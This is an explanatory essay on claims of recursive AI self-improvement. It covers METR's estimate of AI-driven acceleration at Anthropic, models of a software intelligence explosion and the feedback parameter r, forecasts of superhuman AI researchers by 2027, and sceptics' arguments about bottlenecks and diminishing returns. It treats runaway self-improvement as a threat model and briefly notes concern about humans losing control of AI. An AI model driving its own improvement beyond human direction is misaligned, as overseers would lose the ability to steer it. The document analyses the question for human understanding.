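# Claims of rapid AI self-improvement and the engineering limits they face

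## What is claimed, and what it takes to build a better AI model

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do more of the same work. The idea dates from the 1960s but remained speculation for decades. It became a practical question when AI companies began using their own models to write software, run experiments and search for better ways to train the next model. Companies, forecasters and critics now disagree about where this leads. Some expect progress to speed up moderately, while others expect each new model to arrive sooner than the last until nobody can keep up.

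METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks studying internal data at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Its November 2026 report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, estimates that the company's pace of improvement was about twice that of a year before, mostly because AI helped with the research. The estimate covers only "well specified tasks", as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes. According to Luisa Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR thinks the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

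To judge such a claim, a reader needs to know what got faster and why, because the same rise in test scores can have different causes. Benjamin Todd considered several in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, after an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored unusually well. Anthropic might have been catching up with its rivals. It might have used an unusual amount of computing power on that model, bringing forward gains that would have come later anyway. Or AI might have made its researchers far more productive, in which case the faster pace could last. Telling these explanations apart takes some knowledge of how a company makes a model.

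### How a company makes a new model

Work on a new model starts with ideas, such as a change to the design of the neural network, a cleaner mix of training text, or a way to keep the chips busier. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay from around the start of 2026, describes most AI research as slow, hard work for small and medium gains of this kind. Together, these gains improve algorithmic efficiency, so a given level of capability takes less computation. The essay cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of roughly a fourfold gain per year at a single company.

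AI companies have plenty of ideas but are short of people with research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. They offer the best of these people tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its 2026 account of how it uses Claude, lists taste and judgement among the areas where people still have the advantage.

The next step is to run small experiments, because testing every idea on a full-size model would cost far too much. A researcher trains one small model with the change and another without it, then compares them. AI has become very good at parts of this. Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 sped the code up about threefold in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four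 to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns against treating these figures as speed-ups of real training, since they depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code is.

Compute remains scarce at this stage. The word means the calculations that specialised chips perform and, loosely, the chips themselves. Experiment compute is the share that researchers use to test ideas before the main training run. A company has a limited number of chips, so a team with ten times as many ideas may just have a longer queue of experiments. Results from small experiments can also fail to hold in full-size models. Claude agents (AI systems that carry out long pieces of work by themselves) ran a safety research project in April 2026 and did far better than two human researchers, but their result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

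The company also needs training data. For a language model this is mostly text and code, which staff and software filter for quality. Good data is limited, and some of it does not exist yet. Hyperdimensional gives the example of perception data that might teach robots to do physical labour, which somebody has to go out and collect however many automated researchers the company has.

The main training run comes next. Over weeks or months, thousands of chips feed the data through the network, which predicts each next piece of text. After each attempt, the training program adjusts the network's billions of internal numbers so that the prediction would have been slightly better. Chips, electricity and money limit the amount of computation spent on training, called training compute. Extra researchers cannot speed up a run much once it has started, though they can keep it from going wrong. At Anthropic,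 a routine upgrade once began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude traced the fault to a single debugging setting in about two hours, work that would normally take two to three days.

After its main training run, a model can continue a text but is not yet very good at completing long tasks. Much of that skill comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and the training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl report in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that by late 2025 every major general-purpose model went through this training. They add that the year's gains came largely without bigger training runs, and that results were striking where answers are easy to verify.

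Reinforcement learning depends on a supply of verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can automatically check as right or wrong with little computation. For example, a program can check in seconds whether software passes its tests, but finding out whether a research plan was wise may take months and many chips.

After training, the company uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method, to find out whether the new model is better. Two summary measures come up often in this debate. A time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), made by the research group Epoch AI, combines each model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* explains that Anthropic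 calculates its own version partly from internal tests, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

Reliable tests are scarce because models improve beyond what the tests can measure. On SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, scores rose from a few percent to nearly full marks in two years, and a test that every model passes cannot show which is best. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its task set gives unreliable measurements for time horizons above 16 hours. The shortage also affects the earlier stages of building a model, because researchers must be able to measure small improvements to tell good ideas from useless ones.

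Before release, staff check the model for faults and dangerous abilities. People who can judge the findings are scarce, and Rodriguez worries that each quicker round leaves them less time. After release, customers use chips that researchers could have used. But a company can use a model to help build its successor before releasing it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the systems behind the speed-up METR measured were internal, and that Anthropic had finished training three of them between July and October 2026 without releasing them.

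### Four claims that people run together

Statements about AI building AI usually make one of four claims, and it is easy to slide from one to the next:

1. AI writes much of the code.
2. AI makes researchers faster at their own work.
3. The company's models improve faster overall.
4. The improvement feeds on itself without limit.

Anthropic's figures support the claim about code. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company added to its main codebase, and in the second quarter of the year the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. But having AI write more of the code does not by itself make programmers faster. Suppose a programmer used to spend three hours writing a piece of software and one hour checking it. AI now writes it in ten minutes, but the code is unfamiliar and takes the programmer nearly four hours to read and repair,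 so the job still takes about four hours. Anthropic does not say this is happening to its own engineers, but it does say the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. It also says that human code review has become a new bottleneck, meaning a step that limits the whole process no matter how much capacity the other steps have.

Researchers can also work much faster without models improving much faster. Suppose an experiment needs one day of coding and four days of running on chips. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the experiment takes 4.1 days instead of five, which is only about 1.2 times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law: the parts of a process that have not sped up limit how much faster the whole process can go. The researcher could start other experiments in the meantime, but only if other chips are idle.

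The individual speed-up is how many times faster one worker completes their own tasks with AI than without it, while the overall speed-up is how many times faster an AI company's models improve than they would without AI help. The overall speed-up appears to be much smaller in practice. Anthropic staff who used the company's strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express, while the company's benchmark scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before. The figure of 12 comes from informal polls and interviews and may well be too high, but it would have to be overstated by a factor of six for the two speed-ups to match.

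Part of the gap may come from how people use the time they save. In a separate survey of AI use, METR (2026) found that participants' median estimate of their speed gain was threefold, but they estimated that the value of their work rose only 1.4 to 2 times. Some of the extra output is work that people would previously have skipped, such as exploratory tools and long-postponed cleanup.

Automated researchers may also outnumber the good ideas left to find. Hyperdimensional considers a company with ten times as many researchers, most of them AI. If gains grew in proportion to the workforce, the yearly improvement in efficiency would rise from fourfold to fortyfold, which the essay considers unlikely. It also considers an eightfold improvement, or 4.8-fold if the human researchers had already been finding most of what there was to find.

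Models can start improving faster for reasons other than AI's help with research. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when coding agents were not yet good enough to explain the change. It coincided with reasoning models, which companies train with extensive reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI also found that progress had sped up on three of the four measures it examined, and that reasoning models seemed to be driving it. nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic's acceleration is the same change happening later at that company. But METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

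Even if AI really has doubled the pace of progress, the pace won't necessarily double again. If the gain is a one-off, each two years' worth of progress at the old pace will take one year. Rodriguez describes what might happen if the speed-up kept growing, with successive two-year blocks of progress taking a year, six months, three months and then six weeks. The total never reaches 24 months, so on paper unlimited progress fits inside two years. In reality something would run out first, such as the supply of chips. Both scenarios begin with the same doubling, so measuring the first year can't show which one is happening. That depends on whether better AI speeds up research by more than the remaining improvements get harder to find.

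### Assistance and full automation

The runaway version of the self-improvement claim goes back to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far outdoes any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good expected this to lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

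Good's argument starts from a machine that already surpasses people at everything, including research taste. The 2026 evidence concerns something more modest. Staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting people, not by working fully autonomously, according to findings the blogger thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The term "recursive self-improvement" can hide this difference. Anthropic reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and says it has not reached that point, while others use it for any loop in which AI helps build better AI.

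A company's progress can speed up a great deal without full automation. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for missing this possibility in its argument. Anthropic's current safety policy does allow for it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Ajeya Cotra, 2026) describes the policy's two conditions for "dramatic" acceleration. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the cause must plausibly be AI's automation of that research rather than growth in compute or other inputs. Anthropic could meet both conditions while people still chose every research direction.

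## The case that self-improvement will soon be fast

People who expect runaway progress are mostly thinking about full automation of AI research and development, not today's assistance. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper from the research group Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask what would happen if AI reached that stage and the stock of chips then stopped growing. This assumption makes their case harder to prove, because more chips would probably keep arriving. But it also addresses the usual reason for expecting slow progress, which is that better chips take years to design and make. If progress still kept accelerating on the same chips, the result would be what they call a software intelligence explosion.

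The argument for fast self-improvement needs four things to be true. AI must become able to do all the tasks in AI research. Companies must be able to run automated researchers in very large numbers. Better software must then make those researchers more numerous or more capable without any new chips. Finally, further improvements must not become harder to find so quickly that the growing workforce can't keep up.

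### A workforce that companies can copy

When Eth and Davidson wrote in March 2025, AI could beat human experts at some research tasks with a two-hour limit, but people did better when they had more time. They expected AI to take over most research tasks before it could do all of them, and they expected progress to speed up along the way. For example, if AI did 95% of the tasks, human researchers could concentrate on the remaining 5%, which would get 20 times as much human effort as before. Davidson (2026) has since written, in *Updates from METR report*, that AI is already much better at AI research, and is improving faster, than he had realised.

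A company can run many copies of a model because training it takes far more computation than running one copy. Once training ends, the same chips can run the copies. Eth and Davidson estimate that the chips used to train a leading model in early 2025 could run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words per second.

The number of copies a company can run also grows as models get bigger. By a common rule of thumb, a company with 100 times as much training compute should build a model ten times as large and train it on ten times as much data. Each copy then needs ten times as much computing power to run, so with 100 times the computing power, the company can run ten times as many copies. Eth and Davidson therefore expect the first fully automated researchers to do as much thinking as millions of excellent human researchers. They estimate that perhaps hundreds of thousands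 of people worldwide do AI software research, most of whom don't work on the most advanced models.

The first automated researchers might be much less capable than this. If an AI had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson think this would cause a delay of months or a few years, because software keeps needing less compute to run. They estimate that its efficiency was doubling about every six months, a compromise between studies of the compute needed for training (about eight months) and for running models (about four). They guess that a huge automated workforce would cut the doubling time to a month or two.

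### When the loop speeds up and when it fizzles

Faster progress may not lead to an explosion, because the gains could run out. To show what determines whether they do, Eth and Davidson imagine a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is efficient enough to run two such researchers on the same chips.

Now suppose that the next doubling takes six papers, and the one after that 18. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write 18. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress slows down even though the workforce keeps growing. If the next doublings take only three papers and then four and a half, they last one and a half months and then a little over one. Improvements get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up as long as each doubling takes less than twice as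 much work as the one before, because the workforce doubles each time.

The feedback parameter, r, is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort is all the work ever put into the problem. Software includes the AIs' abilities as well as their efficiency, so an improvement that makes them cleverer counts as one doubling if it helps research as much as having twice as many of them would.

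The condition for an explosion follows in a few steps. Call the level of software A and the cumulative effort X.

- A grows in proportion to X^r, meaning X to the power r. To double A, the researchers must multiply X by 2^(1/r).
- Since X grows by the same factor at every doubling, the new work needed also grows by that factor. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before.
- AI does all the research, so the amount of work done per month is proportional to A. During each doubling the workforce is twice as productive as during the previous one.
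- Dividing the extra work by the extra productivity gives 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1). Each doubling takes this many times as long as the one before.

When r is exactly 1, the result is 1 and every doubling takes the same time. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and if r is below 1, each takes more.

If r = 1.2, each doubling needs about 1.78 times as much work as the last, but the workforce is twice as productive, so the doubling takes only 0.89 times as long. If the first doubling takes a month, the seventh takes half a month, and 18 doublings fit into about eight months. By then the software is roughly 260,000 times as good. In theory, the number of doublings becomes infinite a little after nine months.

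With r = 0.7, each doubling needs 2.69 times as much work as the last and takes about 35% longer. If the first doubling again takes one month, Eth and Davidson calculate that the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. The software still becomes about 30 times as good in a bit under a year. That is perhaps similar to the yearly gain of leading AI systems when they wrote, which came from new chips and higher spending as well as software. So even if each doubling takes longer than the last, there could be a year of rapid progress at a time when AI could already do all AI research.

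These calculations leave out some complications. Ten researchers working for one month usually achieve less than one researcher working for ten months, because they duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. Including this effect would bring both examples closer to steady growth. The parameter r must also fall to zero as software approaches the limit of what a fixed set of chips can do.

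Eth and Davidson see no reason why the limit should be only slightly above the first automated researchers. They compare AI training with human learning. By their estimate, a brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and productive adulthood, while companies were already using close to 10^26 to train their largest models. If that is right, training could become at least 100 times more efficient just by matching people. But the comparison depends on an estimate of the brain's computing power that could be far off.

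### Estimates of the feedback parameter

Nobody has observed a fully automated research loop, so researchers estimate r from research done by people. They measure how fast software in a field improved and how fast the research effort grew, then compare the two. Eth and Davidson collected the figures below, most of them from Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of r | What the estimate is based on |
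|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) | Computation needed to train a system to a given standard, 2012–2022 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Amount of training data needed, not computation |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Methods that mostly don't use neural networks |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | Older programs without neural networks |
| Logic-puzzle solvers (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 | Methods that mostly don't use neural networks |
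| Algorithms in general | about 4 | Typical gain of 28% a year, against growth of about 7% a year in US programmers and computing graduates |

Most of the estimates of r are above 1, but they vary a lot, and several come from fields that have little to do with modern AI. Eth and Davidson consider the image-recognition estimate the most relevant of Epoch AI's, but its range runs from below 1 to above 1. It also depends on a count of the people who published papers on the subject, which doesn't measure how good the researchers were or how many chips they had. For language models, Eth and Davidson could cite only a preliminary internal analysis by Epoch AI, which suggested that r was at least as high.

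Later work has not narrowed the range much. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability lies above 1, but the range again extends below it. The essay describes the available measures of both research effort and progress as very imperfect.

Eth and Davidson adjust these figures in two steps to reach their own estimate. They first raise them, because the studies miss some kinds of progress. Work done after the main training run, such as fine-tuning a model or giving it better tools, might double r. New abilities, as opposed to doing the same things more cheaply, might double it again. These adjustments give a best guess of roughly 1 to 4. Davidson had earlier estimated higher values of r for hardware, about 7 for computers over their history and about 5 for the graphics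 chips used in AI, though both figures may be somewhat too high.

Eth and Davidson then lower the guess to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers gained computing power every year throughout the historical progress. Both steps are judgements rather than measurements, and the final range allows for either outcome. They give a 30–60% chance of a software intelligence explosion if chips stay fixed and people don't intervene.

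### How far an explosion could go

Even if r is above 1, the explosion might be slow or soon run into limits. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) tried to estimate its size. They expect full automation to immediately speed up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32 compared with 2020–2024, with a median of 8. They give about a 60% chance that progress then keeps accelerating, at least at first.

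Davidson and Houlden think it about 60% likely that more than three years of AI progress would fit into less than one year, and about 20% likely that more than ten years would. By a year of progress they mean a year at recent rates, including the contribution of new chips. They illustrate the scale with an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which about six years of progress might take a company from 30,000 AIs at the level of a top expert, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, to 30 million much more capable ones that think 120 times as fast. But Davidson and Houlden describe their model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

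Training time could also slow the loop, because even millions of automated researchers would have to wait for each run to finish. Eth and Davidson reply that a company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run. If the first run takes two months and each later run is 10% shorter than the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months. If each run is 25% shorter, they all fit into eight. The model would improve more slowly, however, because the company couldn't also use those gains to make it better. Using a separate model, Davidson estimated that the need for retraining would make the time from full automation to superhuman AI between one and three times as long, so he expects retraining to delay progress but not stop it.

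### From automated coding to the forecasts for 2027

Forethought's papers are mostly about what happens after full automation, and leave open when it will arrive. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, tries to forecast when. Its AI Futures Model has three stages. AI automates coding, then it automates research taste, and then an intelligence explosion may follow.

The coding stage ends with the Automated Coder. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The model's estimate of when this will happen starts from METR's time horizons for coding tasks, which help determine how much "effective compute" an Automated Coder would need. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so it grows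 when companies use more chips or find better methods. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added ways to estimate the date from productivity gains and company revenue.

An Automated Coder can build any experiment but may lack the research taste to pick the ones worth running. The next milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), also has excellent research taste. At that point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The third and last milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. In the model, each increase in automation speeds up research, which makes the next increase come sooner.

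*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) gives the project's current forecasts. All the forecasters expect SAR to arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much. They give a 35–65% chance that TED-AI will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts are much earlier than those they made less than three months before.

Lifland and colleagues say that METR's report on Anthropic changed their views more than any other piece of evidence. From METR's estimate of a doubling, and its guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, they calculate that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Even with the most aggressive settings, their own model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

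Producing a factor of 1.7 would take a far larger increase in research work. Cotra estimates the increase needed for a doubling. Progress comes partly from new chips, which AI hasn't made arrive any faster, so researchers would have to find better methods about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding methods takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times. The faster pace also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to ten times. That is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported, but the estimate depends heavily on assuming that labour and experiments matter equally.

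To see when SAR would arrive if METR is right, Lifland and colleagues tried several methods.

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Continue the trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Continue the trend in how much each extra ECI point adds to research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Continue the growth in productivity that staff report | Mid-2028 |
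| Use Davidson's simple model, assuming that an explosion happens | Some time in 2027 |
| Run the AI Futures Model, keeping only results that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. Several use data from the same company over the same few months, so an error in those data would shift more than one predicted date. The trend in research taste, for example, reaches SAR in 2027 even without further acceleration, but only if the recent pace is real and continues.

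The February date needs particular care because it comes from a small and unusual part of the model's output. The forecasters ran their model with many different settings and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026, which were very few. In a typical one of these runs, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September. When the forecasters also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2 times in May, the model gave later dates. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, warned that there might be errors, and could not determine why their earlier forecasts had been wrong.

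Others who take the evidence seriously are somewhat less sure. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at a little under 50% and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as expected rather than just possible. Outsiders also can't check the main evidence. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important parts of METR's report, saying they were proprietary and could help competitors.

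### The premise its holders trust least

Davidson considers METR's report strong evidence that full automation is close, but only moderate evidence that an explosion will follow. A revised version of Davidson's post, from six days later, adds that the conclusion about automation depends on taking METR's report at face value.

To judge the chance of an explosion, Davidson divides the loop into three links and asks what the report implies about each. One link is that more capable AI provides more research labour. The evidence for this is much stronger than he had expected, since a moderate rise in ECI came with a large rise in labour. Another is that more research effort produces more capable AI. This link also looks a little stronger, because some recent progress seems to have come from improvements, such as reinforcement learning, that were easier to find than he had thought.

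The weak point is the link between them, which requires extra labour to increase total research effort even when the company has no extra chips for experiments. The same concern led Eth and Davidson to lower their estimate of r in 2025. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* also calls this assumption critical, and warns that a model in which thinking alone drives progress will overstate the case for fast self-improvement if experiments matter and don't become much cheaper.

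Davidson argues that the doubling at Anthropic rules out the strictest version of the objection, in which a shortage of compute would already have stopped labour from helping. A shortage could still begin to matter later, which he had always found more plausible. Some of the best new methods may also work only in larger models than anyone has trained before, so researchers with a fixed number of chips would never find them. For these reasons he still calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable". He counts METR's statement that it foresees no bottlenecks as evidence for one, but, as thezvi points out, Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that statement.

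## The case that self-improvement will stay gradual

Many sceptics of runaway self-improvement start from Davidson's doubt about whether extra labour keeps producing gains without extra chips. They accept that AI already helps to build AI, and most expect very fast progress over the next few years, but they deny that each improvement will bring the next one sooner without limit. Their reasons are largely independent, so a reader can accept one and reject another.

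### An early version from 2017

The AI researcher François Chollet made several of the sceptics' arguments in an essay in November 2017, before today's language models existed. He argued that no mind has general intelligence, because every mind is specialised for the problems around it. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. He also argued that human ability depends on tools, books and institutions as well as brains, and that self-improving systems such as science run into bottlenecks. In his view, science progresses at a roughly steady pace even though the number of scientists keeps growing.

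Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long warned of an intelligence explosion, responded a few days later in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that the no-free-lunch theorem Chollet cited covers every conceivable problem, but the real world is orderly. Human brains work on the Moon, although evolution never prepared them for it, because learning from past experience works there too.

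Chollet's point about specialisation has held up poorly, because the same language models now write software, prove theorems and help to run experiments. There is more support for his point about bottlenecks. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* describes work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has cost more research spending than the last. But they also find that progress has accelerated, which doesn't fit Chollet's view that the pace is steady.

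### Friction in the loop

In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert lists three conditions for a runaway self-improvement loop. Models must keep improving themselves and producing new models, each model must bring bigger improvements than the last, and the loop must not lose efficiency as it runs. Lambert thinks friction breaks all three conditions. He expects AI to become central to AI development, but thinks that in hindsight progress will look more like a straight line than an exponential curve.

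Some of the friction comes from complexity. Lambert borrows the idea of a "complexity brake" from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. Building a leading model is already very complicated, and Lambert expects it to become more so. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty of post-training, the work done after the main training run, lies in gaining the last 1–3% of performance without damaging the model's other abilities.

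The research AI can automate is also narrow. Agents are good at improving a single score, such as a small model's prediction error. But a lower error doesn't always make a model more useful, and the best researchers have to make many ideas work together while watching many measures. Lambert remembers similar excitement during his doctorate about AutoML, software that searched automatically for better model designs, but AutoML never changed his job. If agents get better at narrow tasks like these without getting better at designing models, the loop won't amplify itself.

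Lambert also expects each additional agent to contribute less, because agents built on similar models tend to come up with similar solutions and need human supervision. A researcher can gain a lot from three or four agents, but Lambert thinks few people can make good use of 30 or 40, and fewer still could think of 300 or 400 tasks a day. He expects AI models to have the same difficulty when they direct other agents. The pace of progress would then depend on the intuition of a few top researchers and on how long experiments take.

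Finally, people at AI companies decide how to divide chips between customers and research, and research teams compete for their share. Lambert doubts that a company would let AI models run experiments from start to finish with billions of dollars' worth of computing power, so people would remain involved. He thinks their involvement has little effect on the pace of progress but is important for anyone worried about losing control of AI.

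Some researchers already run more than three or four agents at once. By mid-October 2026, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four at once and over 10% were running at least 16, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Agents can also start other agents, so a researcher doesn't have to think of every task. But these counts don't show how much useful work the extra agents did.

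The best reply to Lambert is that friction can slow a self-improvement loop without stopping it. Historical estimates of r already include the growing difficulty of finding improvements, and most of the estimates Eth and Davidson collected are above 1, which would be enough for progress to accelerate. Two economists writing for METR (2026) considered whether shortages of data, compute or experiments would soon end an acceleration. They did not find overwhelming evidence for any of these, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

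The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disputes the claim that AI research is too broad to automate. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, he compares it to mathematics, where AI has done well by persisting and by connecting ideas from different fields. Patel says that wherever AI could practise thousands of times on problems with checkable answers, it has gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. He thinks AI research also allows this kind of practice, but testing a new training method costs far more than checking a formal proof.

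### A loop that is too weak

Lambert doesn't say how much friction would prevent a runaway. Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction author, tried to calculate this in September 2026. He first divided AI self-improvement into five types. In Type 1, AI makes human researchers more productive. In Types 2 to 4, AI becomes increasingly autonomous, but returns still diminish. In Type 5, returns accelerate and self-improvement runs away to superintelligence.

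Naam sees real progress on Types 1 and 2, since AI helps researchers and powerful models can train smaller ones. He sees no clear evidence of Type 3, despite strong claims from the Chinese company Alibaba, and certainly none of Type 4. He expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, but doubts that this would lead to Type 5 without a major conceptual breakthrough.

He estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5–10 times stronger just to sustain itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a similar measure, a "reproduction number" with a threshold of 1, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder.

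If researchers make a model 10% better and the loop has a strength of 0.2, the better model helps them gain another 2%, then 0.4%, and so on, with the total approaching 12.5%. With a strength of 1, every round adds another 10%, so improvement continues without outside help. Above 1, each round adds more than the last.

The strength of a simple loop is the product of the strengths of its links. Economists measure a link's strength by its elasticity, the percentage by which the output rises when the input rises by 1%. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses elasticities to work out under what conditions AI could keep accelerating its own progress without growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs.

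Naam's argument relies heavily on evidence of diminishing returns. In one example, OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. Since 124 to the power of 0.1 is about 1.6, the elasticity of this link is about 0.1, and each doubling of token use came with only about 7% more experiments. Even if every other link had an elasticity of 1, this link alone would make the loop ten times too weak.

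Naam also points to steep diminishing returns from longer training and from giving models more time to think, and notes that OpenAI's agents could complete only short research tasks without help. He calls the resulting estimate tentative, says it needs better data, and admits that he could be underestimating AI progress, as other forecasters have.

The weakest assumption is that returns measured while people direct the agents will still apply once AI does all the research. Naam is right that full automation wouldn't remove diminishing returns, but it might make them less steep. A person who has to read and check everything can't use 124 times as much output, whereas automated researchers could do much of the checking themselves.

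The token figure also overstates the growth in labour, because agent use grew from a very small base. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work* reports that the median researcher hardly used agents at the start of the year. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. If an agent's day was worth as much as a person's, total labour had grown about fourfold, which gives an elasticity of about a third instead of a tenth. If it was worth less, labour had grown less and the elasticity was higher. OpenAI also warned that a shortage of compute might increasingly limit how fast experiments can run, so the number of experiments may not measure how useful the agents are.

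The economists writing for METR think the most uncertain part of their calculation is the effect of better models on the pace of algorithmic progress, and they call their estimates "very loose". A precise-looking multiple such as Naam's therefore depends on numbers that nobody has measured well.

Naam had also argued that AI progress showed no sign yet of speeding up. METR's report on Anthropic, which appeared two months later, weakens this argument, but the evidence from OpenAI fits it better. On OpenAI's internal version of the ECI, its models had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI measured 14 points a year for leading models since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is only about 17% higher, and the two versions may not be fully comparable.

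### Many copies of the same researcher

A company could try to make up for a weak self-improvement loop by running far more agents. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that a large group of agents can finish many separate tasks quickly. In the experiments he reviews, though, adding agents soon stops helping much with harder problems.

The number of agents needed to double output depends heavily on how quickly returns diminish. If output rises as the number of agents to the power of 0.5, doubling output takes four times as many agents. At a power of 0.2 it takes 32 times as many, and at 0.1 it takes 1,024 times as many. Naam thinks the best evidence on larger teams points to even weaker returns, logarithmic at best, where each doubling of the workforce adds the same fixed amount of output. If each doubling of software efficiency also takes, say, 50% more work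 than the one before, the work needed will eventually grow faster than the output, and progress will slow.

Models that predict an explosion assume much better returns. In Eth and Davidson's simple example, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. Naam reports that a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues assumes that, at a fixed level of software, doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast.

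OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, seems to count against Naam's argument. About 10,000 agents worked on it at once during an 88-hour run. Naam replies that OpenAI used that many agents, but nobody knows how much the additional ones contributed. He also admits that the available experiments are imperfect.

A stronger reply is that better software would make the researchers more capable as well as more numerous. Naam's evidence concerns large teams of existing models, but a runaway would involve successively better ones. He agrees that the intelligence of each agent matters a great deal. The question is then whether today's agents can make the discoveries that lead to much better ones, and experiments with more copies of the same model can't test that.

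Even a strong self-improvement loop might not produce a runaway in the strict mathematical sense, meaning growth that becomes infinite at a particular date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds that such growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply, because the time each round of improvement takes would have to fall rapidly towards zero. If building and testing a new model always took at least a week, growth could still be faster than exponential but would never become infinite.

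*Unbundling the intelligence explosion* describes a model in which even a loop with r at 0.7 might bring 3.5 years' worth of progress in the first year after full automation. Naam himself expects AI to improve far faster than nearly any other technology.

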